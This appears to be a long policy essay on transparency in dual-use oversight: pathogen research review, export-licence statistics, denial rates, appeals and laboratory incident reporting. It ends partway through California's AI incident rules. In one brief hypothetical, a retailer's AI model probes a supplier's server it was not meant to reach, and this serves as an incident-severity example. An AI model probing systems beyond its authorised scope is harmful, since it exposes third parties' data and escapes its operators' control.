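The health department's review grew out of a dispute about influenza. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Supporters thought such work would help identify dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape or that someone would copy it. The government stopped funding some such experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing them.

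The framework covers research likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", which is a pathogen that has been made more transmissible or more virulent and is likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill. The funding agency, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first has a proposal judged for scientific merit. If the work seems to meet the definition, the agency refers it to a panel of officials with different kinds of expertise. The panel advises the agency, which makes the final funding decision.

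The panel has eight published criteria. The science must be sound, the pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic, and the possible benefits must justify the risks. There must be no safer method that would work equally well. The laboratory must be able to do the work safely and respond to an accident, and the researchers must be expected to communicate their results responsibly. The last two criteria concern continuing oversight of the grant and the ethics of the work. Like the criteria for software flaws, these list what reviewers have to consider but don't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk.

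The department did not publish the panel's membership, although its chair spoke at public meetings. In February 2019 the journal *Science* reported that the panel had cleared two influenza projects, one from each laboratory in the original dispute, and that the department had not announced either decision. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby objected in *The Washington Post* that the public could not see how the reviewers had weighed the risks against the benefits. Officials cited the need to protect confidential information in grant applications, which was a good reason to withhold parts of a proposal but did not explain why the reviewers should be anonymous.

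By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Few laboratories do this kind of work, so the low number alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong. But the panel could review only what the funding agencies sent it. It never saw the NIH's grant for bat coronavirus research, part of which took place in Wuhan, because the NIH had decided that the grant fell outside the definition. Scientists and politicians have argued about that decision ever since. A full list of the panel's members would not have helped them, since NIH officials made the decision. As with software flaws, outsiders need to know who decides which cases the panel sees.

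Two official bodies called for changes in early 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the health department to set a clearer standard for referring projects and to share more non-sensitive information about its review, including the expertise of those involved. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended a broader definition and an end to blanket exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work. It also wanted the department to be more open about how it made decisions.

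The White House issued a new policy in May 2024. It covered research funded by any federal agency and made the scientist and a review committee at their institution responsible for the first assessment. Work on the most dangerous enhanced pathogens would still need review by a federal department. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for a public source of information about the affected projects, including those that had been stopped. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

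A public list of projects would address part of the 2019 criticism, since outsiders would no longer depend on journalists to learn what the government had approved or stopped. The list would not show who made those decisions or whether they had a personal interest in the outcome.

### Names, offices and recusals

The strongest reason to keep a reviewer's name private is the risk of harassment. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15 per cent said they had received death threats. People who had been attacked may have been more likely to reply, so the share among all such scientists was probably lower. Even so, a reviewer of pandemic research could reasonably worry. A department that cannot protect its reviewers may be left with only those who do not mind a public fight. A weaker reason for secrecy is to prevent lobbying, since applicants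 who know the reviewers' names can approach them or hint at future favours. But the few laboratories in this field can probably guess many of the names already. If so, secrecy disadvantages newcomers and the public more than established applicants.

The argument for publishing reviewers' names is that conflicts of interest in a small field are often personal. A reviewer may have written papers with the applicant, trained in the same laboratory or competed for the same grant. Another scientist might recognise such a connection at once, but an ethics officer reading a financial disclosure form could miss it. For the equities process, agency names reveal much of what matters, because the main worry is that the NSA or the CIA will put its own mission first. They reveal less about the pathogen panel, where two members from the same office can have entirely different ties to an applicant.

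The NIH compromises in ordinary grant review by publishing the rosters of the committees that judge applications without telling applicants which members reviewed their proposals. This works because a committee may handle dozens of applications. But if the whole pathogen panel discusses each case and there have been only three cases, anyone who knows the roster knows who took part. If such a panel names only its senior members, it can still publish the offices and expertise of the others.

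Publishing the panel members' offices would reveal one important kind of conflict of interest. If half of the members came from the agency that wanted to fund the research, readers could question the panel's independence without knowing any names. Listing their expertise as well would show whether the panel included anyone who understood laboratory safety or ethics. These descriptions have to be broad, like "a virologist," which fits thousands of people, because one as specific as "a specialist in the transmission of H5N1 between ferrets" might fit only five.

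The panel can also report the total number of recusals, in which a member withdraws from a case because of a conflict. If ten members each review three projects in a year and members withdraw four times, the panel could report four recusals out of 30 chances to take part. It should also report any waivers that let a member with a declared conflict stay. A report of no recusals might mean that nobody had a conflict, or that nobody admitted to one. To tell the difference, someone has to compare the members' names with their publications, grants and investments. An inspector general could do this in private, with help from scientists who know the field, and publish the number of undeclared conflicts.

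Written reasons would do the most to answer Lipsitch and Inglesby, because a reviewer's connections don't determine whether the decision is sound. For the criterion about safer methods, the panel might write that it considered a weakened strain but rejected it because the strain did not spread in the way the researchers wanted to study. An outside virologist could then challenge the claim that no safer method would work, even if the panel left out the mutations and the laboratory technique. Removing technical detail can weaken the public explanation, since the argument for an experiment may depend on the mutation that the panel has to hide. In that case, the public version should say which criterion the missing passage concerns, and the full text should go to an overseer.

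The equities board could not publish its reasons for keeping a flaw while the flaw still worked. Once the maker had repaired it and users had installed the repair, much of the danger would be gone, and the board could explain why it had kept the flaw and what had changed its mind. Some reasons would have to stay secret longer to protect an intelligence operation. For the ten flaws the board reconsidered in fiscal 2023, the first step would be to find out which ones the makers have repaired, information that ODNI says nobody collects.

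## Approvals, denials and appeals

The equities board and the pathogen panel decide few cases and publish little about the results. Export licensing offices decide tens of thousands of applications a year, and some have published the outcomes in detail. These offices control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses, and some also license weapons. An exporter of machine tools, for example, tells the office who will receive them and what they will be used for, and the office approves or refuses the sale.

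In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues dual-use licences. The British equivalent is the Export Control Joint Unit. The figures below come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, and the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The British column covers standard individual export licences, the main type.

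| | US, fiscal 2023 | US, calendar 2025 | UK, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications completed | 37,943 | About 30,500 | 15,010 |
| Approved | 32,365 | Not given | 10,414 |
| Refused | 580 | Not given | 501 |
| Returned, withdrawn or stopped | 4,998 | Not given | 1,226 |
| No licence needed | No separate figure | Not given | 2,865 |
| Processing time | 38 days (average) | 62 days (average) | 19 or 20 working days (median) |

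The British total also includes four licences that the government revoked. The UK has two medians because it was moving from an old computer system to a new one.

BIS's latest report omits the outcomes of applications and the total number of appeals. It shows that BIS completed about a fifth fewer applications than in 2023 and took longer over them, but not whether it refused more. BIS did report that it granted only 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025 for sales to companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties it considers a security risk. It contrasted this with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, which it accused of "rubber-stamping" applications. If the older figure covers four years, the rate fell from about 44 licences a month to fewer than two. Without the number of applications, outsiders cannot tell whether BIS refused more of them, left more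 waiting or received far fewer.

### Choosing the denominator

The UK government's annual report gives a refusal rate of 3.6 per cent for export licence applications in 2025, while the government's *Strategic export controls commentary* gives 5 per cent. Most of the difference arises because only the annual report's denominator includes applications for goods that turned out not to need a licence. Neither rate includes the 1,226 applications for standard export licences that exporters withdrew or officials stopped. Counting all of these as refusals would give a rate of 11.5 per cent of completed applications.

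The American figures have the same problem. BIS denied 1.5 per cent of the applications it processed in fiscal 2023 but returned another 13 per cent without a decision, which it can do when an exporter supplies too little information or responds late. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calculates approval rates for exports to China in fiscal 2018 to 2022. Including the returned applications lowers the average by about 20 percentage points, to 73 per cent. Counting every return as a refusal would also mislead, since some exporters add the missing information and get approval.

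The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) counts 487 denials in 2024. EU governments granted 18,549 individual licences that year. If all the denials concerned individual licences, the denial rate was about 2.6 per cent. The denials were worth 0.01 per cent of all goods the EU exported, but that share understates how often governments refuse licences, because most of those goods never needed one.

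An approval rate by value can also differ from one by number, because a few very large applications may dominate it. BIS (2024) disclosed that in 2021 it decided applications worth nearly $560 billion involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, and approved $222 billion, or about 40 per cent. Readers need both the number and the value of applications, or the office's critics and defenders can each pick the figure that suits them.

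### What the breakdowns show

An overall rate also mixes routine sales with dangerous ones. In fiscal 2023 BIS denied 0.3 per cent of applications to export certain less sensitive military items and 1.2 per cent of those for firearms and related goods. Denial rates vary more by destination. Shepardson reported for Reuters that US agencies denied or returned 30.1 per cent of applications involving China in fiscal 2022, and that the China applications took 77 days on average, against about 40 for all applications. CSET points out that BIS does not publish outcomes by the sensitivity of the goods, so outsiders can't tell how many approvals for China were for low-risk items.

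The UK offers the most usable breakdown. Its quarterly statistics give licences issued, refused and revoked for each destination, and separate military from non-military goods. The government's *Strategic export controls licensing data* page also lets registered users filter reports by destination and control list entry. The European Commission breaks down authorisations by destination and, separately, by 52 types of item.

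EU law requires the Commission's annual report to include applications and authorisations for cyber-surveillance items, even those that aren't on the EU's control list. These items can monitor people covertly through their phones and computers. In 2024 governments received 320 applications, 233 of them for systems that intercept telecommunications. They issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials. The other 14 applications may have been withdrawn or still pending at the end of the year.

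Human Rights Watch objected that the Commission's guidelines separate the type of technology from the destination, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. Readers therefore can't tell which countries were to receive interception systems, the fact most relevant to repression. Combining the two would create some very small entries, where a lone licence might identify the seller, but that risk justifies withholding only those entries.

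In the United States, the public generally sees only totals because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications and the decisions on them confidential unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing them is in the national interest. The law protects exporters from rivals who could otherwise learn their customers and prices. Courts have also applied it to documents other than exporters' own files. In April 2026 a federal judge let BIS withhold its proposals to add foreign companies to a restrictions list, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026).

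Congress receives more information than the public under an August 2025 law, which requires a yearly report to its committees on applications to supply listed companies in countries under a US arms embargo. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) explains that the report must name the applicant and the recipient, describe the item, and give the value and the decision. The report is exempt from public disclosure, so it works as a confidential annex. A lawyer quoted in the article worried that a leak could harm a company's reputation and that a later lawsuit would not repair it. The committees could already request all this information, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes, but they now receive it without asking.

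### The same denial rate from two different regimes

Even a denial rate with a clear denominator doesn't show whether reviewers refuse the right people. Let p be the share of applicants who are unfit, s the share of unfit applicants whom reviewers refuse, and f the share of fit applicants whom they refuse by mistake. Then:

denial rate = ps + (1 − p)f

The first term is the correct refusals and the second is the mistaken ones. A published refusal rate gives only their sum, so very different regimes can report the same rate. The table compares two such regimes, each with 10,000 applicants.

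| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit applicants (p) | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
| Unfit applicants refused (s) | 80 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Fit applicants refused (f) | 396 (4%) | 76 (0.8%) |
| Total refused | 476 | 476 |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 17% | 84% |
| Unfit applicants approved | 20 | 100 |

Regimes A and B both report a denial rate of 4.76 per cent. Regime A wrongly denies five times as many honest applicants, and most of the people it denies should have been approved. Regime B approves five times as many unfit applicants because more of them apply, even though its reviewers are just as good at spotting them. Regime B is therefore fairer to applicants, but A may be safer. The same arithmetic applies to laboratory workers who fail a security check and to customers an AI company turns away.

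### Appeals and audits

Appeals can help distinguish regime A from regime B. Suppose that half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with a tenth of the rightly refused, and that the appeal body overturns four out of five of the wrongful refusals it hears and none of the correct ones. Then 158 of 206 appeals (77 per cent) would succeed under regime A, and 30 of 78 (39 per cent) under regime B. A high success rate on appeal therefore suggests that reviewers are refusing too many fit applicants.

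A low overturn rate is harder to interpret. The UK government decided 91 appeals in 2025, upholding the refusal in 87 and overturning it in four. The unit may rarely make mistakes, or the second official may be applying the same faulty standard to the same evidence. It is some protection that a senior official who took no part in the original decision hears the appeal and can consider new information, but that official still works for the government that refused the licence.

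The people who appeal are also an unrepresentative sample, because appealing takes time, money and enough knowledge of the refusal to dispute it. If only one in 20 of Regime A's wrongly refused applicants appealed, Regime A would overturn just 16 refusals, fewer than Regime B, even though it had made five times as many mistakes. Large companies with lawyers may appeal weak cases, and small companies may drop strong ones. Nobody appeals against an approval, so appeals provide no information about unfit applicants who were approved.

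The median British appeal took 106 days in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The government attributes the drop to extra staff and the new computer system. Over the same period, the number of appeals received rose from 50 to 91, although refusals fell. Faster decisions may have encouraged more people to appeal, but one year's figures aren't enough to establish that.

An auditor can avoid self-selection by drawing decisions at random and having experts decide them again without seeing the first result. In a sample of 200 refusals, the auditor would expect about 34 correct ones in Regime A and 168 in Regime B, a clear difference. Approvals need a much larger sample because unfit applicants are rare among them. In 200 approvals, the auditor would expect two unfit applicants in Regime B and probably none in Regime A, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2,000 approvals, the expected numbers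 would be 21 in Regime B and four in Regime A.

These calculations assume that the auditor can recognise an unfit applicant, but a skilled impostor's file may look perfect. Checks after approval can help catch such impostors. In fiscal 2025 BIS carried out 1,840 checks on the users of exported goods, 1,786 of them after shipment, but gave no tally of the results. The State Department does similar checks for weapons exports and publishes its reasons for concern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* lists 55 cases in which the foreign party refused to cooperate and nine in which officials couldn't confirm that it existed. If officials choose to visit the buyers who worry them most, the failure rate will be higher than among all approvals.

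An audit may also examine how an office works without redoing its decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Commerce Department give the other agencies that review applications all the relevant information, and consult them before changing a licence's conditions. The recommendation points to a likely cause of bad decisions but doesn't estimate how many there were. Conditions can also be so tight that an exporter whose application is approved gets little of what it asked for, and a count of approvals would not show this.

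### Refusals outside the count

CSET observes that applying to BIS costs money and takes months, so firms rarely apply unless they expect to succeed. If Regime B published its criteria, and 400 of its 500 unfit applicants therefore decided not to apply and were replaced by fit ones, its refusals would fall from 476 to about 159, even if reviewers judged applications the same way as before.

Refusals can rise after rules are either tightened or loosened. British refusals of standard licences reached 600 in 2024, against a yearly average of 304 from 2008 to 2023, according to Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025). Most concerned China, particularly under new controls on goods for military use, so the rise does not necessarily mean that officials became stricter about other exports. In January 2026 the United States moved some advanced chips from a presumption of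 denial to case-by-case review, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). Companies that had not bothered to apply may now do so, which could increase the number of refusals even though the policy has loosened.

The licensing office itself can discourage exporters. British exporters can ask for advice about a customer before they apply. In 2025 the Export Control Joint Unit answered 9,827 such enquiries and sent 1,085 letters expressing concern about weapons of mass destruction or military use, more than twice the number of formal refusals. The letters only recommend that the exporter apply for a licence, but some exporters presumably drop the sale instead. The UK deserves credit for publishing the number, since the same warnings given by telephone would not appear in the statistics.

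An office can also understate its refusals by persuading applicants to withdraw. If reviewers plan to refuse 20 of 100 applications and persuade 15 of those applicants to withdraw, the office can report five refusals out of 85 decisions, or 6 per cent instead of 20. It might do this to spare applicants a refusal on their record, or because a manager wants the office to look welcoming. Political pressure can also push the rate up. Politicians have attacked BIS for approving too much, and an official who needs to look tough can refuse marginal cases that carry little risk. A regime should never give its reviewers a target denial rate, since the easiest way to reach one is to reclassify cases.

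Delay can have the same effect as a refusal. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that US rules give BIS 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, with pauses in a few circumstances, such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question. BIS described its 62-day average as well within that limit, but the average would be the same if 80 out of 100 applications took 30 days and the other 20 took 190, more than twice the limit.

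An average also leaves out applications that are still waiting. A letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that the bureau was holding routine applications indefinitely. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), companies described applications pending for one to two years, and 56 per cent said comparable ones used to take one to three months. The council's members want licences, so they have an interest in complaining, but BIS could answer them by publishing the number and age of pending applications.

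The UK reports the share of applications it completes on time, which reveals more than an average. Its target for standard licences is to complete 70 per cent within 20 working days and 99 per cent within 60. In 2025 it completed 53 per cent within 20 days and 91 per cent within 60 on its new computer system. But the clock stops while officials wait for information from the exporter, and on the new system it restarts if the exporter amends the application, so an exporter can wait much longer than the recorded time.

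One small table would prevent most of these misunderstandings. It would start with the applications pending on 1 January, add those received during the year, subtract those approved, refused, returned and withdrawn, and end with the number pending on 31 December. If an office moved a case out of the refusals, the case would then have to appear elsewhere in the table. The imaginary retailer's gatekeeper reported 400 applications, 320 approvals and 80 refusals, which leaves none withdrawn or pending. Real figures that added up so neatly would be worth questioning. A bill in Congress, summarised by Congress Docket, would require similar quarterly reports covering applications by status, including those on hold, outcomes, and average and median times by country and type of item. The reports would go to committees, but such totals could mostly be public.

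### Publishing the reasons

The British report shows how far a government can go in explaining refusals. It counts how often officials relied on each of their published criteria. The 508 refusals of individual licences in 2025, including a few for arranging sales between other countries, produced these main reasons:

- risk that the goods would reach an undesirable user or use: 437
- controls on military use: 194
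- national security of the UK and its allies: 113
- arms embargoes: 74

The numbers add up to more than 508 because officials often gave several reasons. A smuggler learns almost nothing from this list, since the criteria were already public and the totals don't show how officials came to suspect anyone.

The first category is arguably too broad, though. It applied to 86 per cent of refusals, and it covers both a buyer who lied about its address and an honest buyer in a country where goods often go missing. The government could safely report concerns about the buyer, the middleman and the destination separately. It should not sort refusals by how officials discovered the problem, such as through customs records or a tip from an ally, because smugglers would then learn which evidence to hide.

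A regime that vets users of a dangerous capability could publish refusals under similar headings: identity not established, security inadequate, skills not shown, proposed use not allowed, and risk of sharing access. It could give applicants the same broad reasons in their letters. Disclosing a reason becomes dangerous when the applicant can remove it without becoming any safer. A company that learns it was refused for keeping no logs can start keeping them, and if it then passes, the screening has worked. But an impostor who learns that the country on his payment card didn't match his certificate will get another card, which makes him more likely to be approved but no more trustworthy.

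Some reasons for denial would help both honest and dishonest applicants. An honest tester who learns that referees could not confirm their experience might name a better referee, while a dishonest one might coach an accomplice. The gatekeeper could tell both only that they had not shown enough skill, and give the full reason to whoever hears the appeal. That official could then ask the honest tester for another referee without revealing what went wrong with the first.

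## Incident counts

Problems can still occur after a regime has carefully vetted and admitted applicants. The US Federal Select Agent Program has published national figures on accidents with dangerous pathogens since 2016. "Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, such as ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run the program together.

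A laboratory that wants to keep, use or transfer a select agent must register. It lists the agents, the people who will handle them, the work and the rooms. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew every three years. The FBI checks the records of each person who will have access. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the find and then destroys the sample or passes it on. It must still report any accident, and these hospital reports matter a great deal when interpreting the totals.

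### How the annual reports began

The program started in 2003 and issued no annual report for 13 years, so most of what the public knew about accidents came from journalists. Young (2014) reported in USA TODAY, in *Hundreds of Bioterror Lab Mishaps Cloaked in Secrecy*, that laboratories had notified the government of more than 1,100 incidents between 2008 and 2012. More than half were serious enough for workers to receive medical evaluation or treatment. Investigators confirmed that workers were infected or sickened in five incidents, and all of those workers recovered. In another case, a cow in a disease-free herd caught brucellosis from a neighbouring research facility, which led to a $425,000 fine.

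Federal laboratories then had embarrassing accidents too. The CDC had an anthrax scare in June 2014, and the next year the Army's Dugway Proving Ground turned out to have shipped live anthrax that it believed it had killed. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2016) said the shipments had gone to laboratories in all 50 states. According to CIDRAP's *CDC to review lab safety; DoD paints anthrax leaks as system failure*, the CDC had referred Dugway for possible enforcement in 2007 over failures to kill samples, but the failures continued. More than 100 laboratories had faced enforcement since 2003, and the government withheld their names, even those of laboratories it had expelled. A company receiving samples from Dugway therefore had no easy way to learn about the 2007 referral.

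The journalists' association IRE credits USA TODAY's investigation with prompting congressional inquiries and a CDC review that led the agency to replace a top laboratory regulator. The White House also told agencies to be more open. WKYC reported that when USA TODAY asked six agencies about incidents in their own laboratories during 2015, five volunteered at least some information. The Department of Homeland Security required a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which can take months or years. In May 2016 the CDC admitted, in response to such a request, that its own laboratories had been cited six times for serious violations since 2003 and that a laboratory in Fort Collins, Colorado, had been suspended, according to CIDRAP's *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016).

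The first annual report came out seven weeks later, on 30 June. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) presents it as a response to the agency's internal review and to a government committee's recommendations. That explanation is probably true but incomplete, because the accidents and the press coverage came before both. The report covered registrations, personnel checks, inspections and their findings, transfers, and thefts, losses and releases. Its most widely reported figure was 199 incidents in which workers might have been exposed. Steenhuysen (2016) reported in *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* that nobody became sick as a result.

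Congress still had concerns after the numbers were published. At a November 2017 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette warned that unless the government reformed the program, "something very bad is going to happen". The Center for Public Integrity's *Deadly bugs on the loose* links the hearing to criticism that the United States, unlike some allies, has no independent regulator for this work. The CDC both oversees select agents and works with them, and its own annual report does not remove that conflict of interest.

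### What the law keeps from the public

Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, federal agencies that hold the program's records may not release certain information in answer to a freedom of information request:

- registration and transfer records that identify a laboratory, its location or the agents it holds
- the national database of laboratories and their agents
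- the security measures at a particular site or for a particular shipment
- any notification of a theft, loss or release
- the parts of an inspection report that identify a laboratory or its agents, if the agency decides that disclosure would endanger the public

Under the last two rules, an agency may withhold a laboratory's name in an inspection report only if it finds a danger, but it must withhold an accident notification whether or not the contents are dangerous. The ban on releasing notifications therefore covers a needlestick with no consequences as well as a missing vial of anthrax. It does not cover summary and statistical information, so the program can publish totals, and it does not authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress.

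The CDC has tried to read the inspection rule as broadly as the accident rule. When a legal group in Hawaii asked for records of violations at a university laboratory, the agency argued that it could always redact a laboratory's identity and location, even if both were already public. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Beat Law Ctr. for the Public Interest* (2019), an appeals court disagreed, ruling that Congress wanted case-by-case decisions and that the agency had to give "tailored reasons". The court did let the CDC withhold its inspectors' names, because someone seeking a toxin could threaten the people who knew the laboratory's layout.

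The accident rule should be treated the same way. Notifications could be published without the site, the agent and the security details, unless an official explained why even that would be dangerous. The CDC, the Agriculture Department and the National Institutes of Health have already given USA TODAY short accounts of accidents in their own laboratories, which shows that this is possible.

### The figures for 2021 and 2024

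The Federal Select Agent Program published its report on 2024 in September 2025. The figures for 2021 come from the program's summary for that year.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 233 | 230 |
| Inspections | 206 | 196 |
| Active personnel risk assessments | 8,367 | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 22 | 18 |
| Reports of theft | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 8 | 9 |
| Reports of release | 177 | 273 |

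As of July 2026, CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* did not yet include the report on 2025. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) had published a separate summary of how quickly it sent inspection reports to laboratories in 2025, but that summary doesn't provide the missing information on accidents.

The program's rules define "release" broadly. The term covers an animal bite, a spill outside a safety cabinet, a torn glove, or work on an open bench with a sample that later proves to contain a select agent, as well as an escape from the laboratory. None of the 273 releases in 2024 led to illness, death or transmission among workers or outside the laboratory. "Loss" is similarly broad. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory.

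The program judged that 42 of the releases carried minimal or no risk and that the other 231 exposed someone. Laboratories provided health services, such as monitoring or antibiotics, to 945 people after 224 of these exposures. Of those people, 876 worked in laboratories not registered with the program. Unregistered laboratories also sent in 190 of the 273 release reports. So most of the recorded danger arose in laboratories that the program does not license or inspect, where staff did not know they had a select agent.

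The breakdown attributes the 945 people to 41 registered and 190 unregistered organisations, a total of 231, but there were only 224 releases and each report has one sender. The 231 may include all the exposures instead of only those that led to health services. The mistake, if it is one, changes little, but an outsider could find it only because the program published the parts as well as the total.

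The program's statements about illness do not always cover workers. For 2024 it reported that no release caused illness, but its 2021 summary ruled out illness only "among the general public", which leaves open whether a worker fell ill. The 2024 report also reviews the program's whole history and finds no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness or death among the public. That is compatible with the five worker infections that USA TODAY found. Using the same sentence each year, with separate numbers for workers and the public, would remove the doubt.

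### Why 18 out of 8,902 is not a denial rate

The program's one-page summary for 2024 lists 8,902 active risk assessments directly above 18 denials. The 8,902 are people who held a valid approval on 31 December 2024. Approvals last three years, so many of these people received theirs in 2022 or 2023, and the total excludes the 18 people who were refused. Dividing 18 by 8,902 gives 0.2 per cent, but this is not a denial rate because the 8,902 are not the decisions made in 2024.

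The full report has a better denominator. The program granted 4,210 approvals during 2024, including renewals. Adding the 18 refusals gives 4,228 decisions and a denial rate of about 0.43 per cent, twice the first figure. This rate is approximate, because someone approved to work at two laboratories counts as two approvals. The renewals matter more, because people who renew have passed the check before. The rate among first-time applicants is probably higher, but the report does not separate the two groups.

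Neither figure measures how strict the regime is overall. The FBI checks for specific legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country, and laboratories submit only the names of people they have decided need access. A laboratory that knows the rules will rarely submit someone who is bound to fail. The fall from 22 denials to 18 also means little, since the annual number ranged from 10 to 30 between 2015 and 2023. Four people appealed in 2024 and all four lost, as one would expect if the check mostly depends on matters of record.

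### From 177 releases to 273

Reports of releases rose by 54 per cent between 2021 and 2024. If reports arrived independently of one another, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = amount of work × accidents per unit of work × share of accidents reported

Suppose laboratories had 300 accidents each year. If they reported 59 per cent of them in 2021 and 91 per cent in 2024, the reported total would rise from 177 to 273 only because laboratories had become more honest or more aware of their accidents. The same totals would appear if laboratories reported every accident but had 54 per cent more of them in 2024, because they did more work or became more careless.

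The number of registered organisations fell slightly and the number of people with access grew by only 6 per cent, so growth in these numbers cannot explain much of the rise. Each person may have done more work in 2024 than during the pandemic, when laboratories were disrupted and the program conducted only 19 of its 206 inspections entirely on site. The pandemic also makes 2021 a poor baseline. The increase is smaller when measured from 2015 (199 reports, a 37 per cent rise) or 2018 (193 reports, a 41 per cent rise).

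Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs* quotes a program document that attributes 66 release reports in 2018 to registered organisations and 127 to unregistered ones. By 2024 the numbers were 83 and 190. Unregistered laboratories therefore account for 63 of the 80 additional reports, or nearly four-fifths, so the rise does not prove that licensed high-security laboratories became much more dangerous.

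It is still unclear what changed in the hospitals, which may have received more infected patients, recognised more of the samples, or learned that they had to report. The program was encouraging them to report, and in 2021 it held two public webinars on the reporting rules, with 411 attendees. Comparing releases with the number of samples in which unregistered laboratories found a select agent could provide some evidence. These laboratories filed about 360 such reports in 2024, or roughly two for every report of a release. If that ratio stayed constant while both numbers rose, the most likely explanation would be more infected samples. The ratio is not an accident rate, though, because one hospital may handle a sample that a different laboratory later identifies.

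Better reporting plausibly explains part of the rise, but the program's published numbers can't show how much. To find out, an auditor could compare reports with records that staff keep for other reasons, such as records of clinic visits after needlesticks. If 50 visits should have led to reports and 40 did, the laboratories reported 80 per cent of those incidents. Repeating the comparison every few years would show whether that share was changing.

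The definition of an incident can also change. The government revised its list of select agents in January 2025, so the next count will cover a different set of organisms. Three species of the bacterium *Brucella* made up 240 of the 1,391 identification reports that the CDC received in 2024. Removing such a common group from a list could sharply reduce the number of release reports without making any laboratory safer. When a regime changes its definitions, it should publish at least one year's total under both the old and new rules.

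### Severity, near misses and corrections

A single incident total counts a torn glove the same as an epidemic. Nuclear regulators avoid this by using an international scale from 0 to 7, where each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one before. The Select Agent Program has no such scale, but its 2024 figures can be sorted into classes like these, shown with equivalents for the retailer whose AI model probed the wrong server.

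| Class | Select agent releases, 2024 | Equivalent for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss: a safeguard stopped the event | No total published | The supplier's firewall blocks the probe |
| Contained failure: a safeguard failed, with little or no exposure | 42 | The probe gets in but reaches no private data |
| Exposure: someone was at risk, with no known injury | 231 | The probe reaches customers' records |
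| Harm to people or systems directly involved | 0 | The supplier's website goes down |
| Wider harm | 0 | The damage spreads to other companies |

Publishing the number of incidents in each class reveals almost nothing sensitive and makes a rising total easier to interpret. If reports of near misses double while harm stays level, staff have probably become more willing to report, but if both double, the regime may have a real problem. Even with no illnesses after 231 exposures, the true risk could be as high as about 1.3 per cent per exposure, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Some workers took preventive antibiotics, so the risk without treatment could be higher.

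Near misses are the most useful class of incident for prevention because there are more of them and they expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. A few appear in the program's list of 14 matters it passed to the FBI in 2024. One involved a trespasser who never reached a registered area, and another involved a suspicious email. A regime can safely publish one-line descriptions like these, but not an account of how the trespasser got past the fence.

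People will not report near misses if they expect punishment. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by having NASA, which does not license pilots, collect the reports and remove the names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not for a crime or a deliberate violation. A gatekeeper for AI models could offer the retailer's red team similar protection for a mistyped address. The gatekeeper's published total would then rise, so an executive who is paid to keep the total low would have a strong reason not to offer the protection.

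Some incidents are discovered only after the figures are published. When the program published its 2021 summary, the FBI had closed eight of the 22 matters referred to it and 14 were pending. Any of the pending investigations could have found that an apparent bookkeeping error was a theft. Suppose the retailer's gatekeeper reports three incidents for 2026 and then finds a fourth in old logs the following March. If it adds the fourth to the 2027 total, 2026 will look safer than it was and 2027 will look worse. It should print "2026: 3, revised to 4" and give the dates of the incident and its discovery. A long gap between those dates would mean that the monitoring had failed for months.

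### California's rules for AI incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state law to require the largest AI developers to report dangerous incidents. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
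2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
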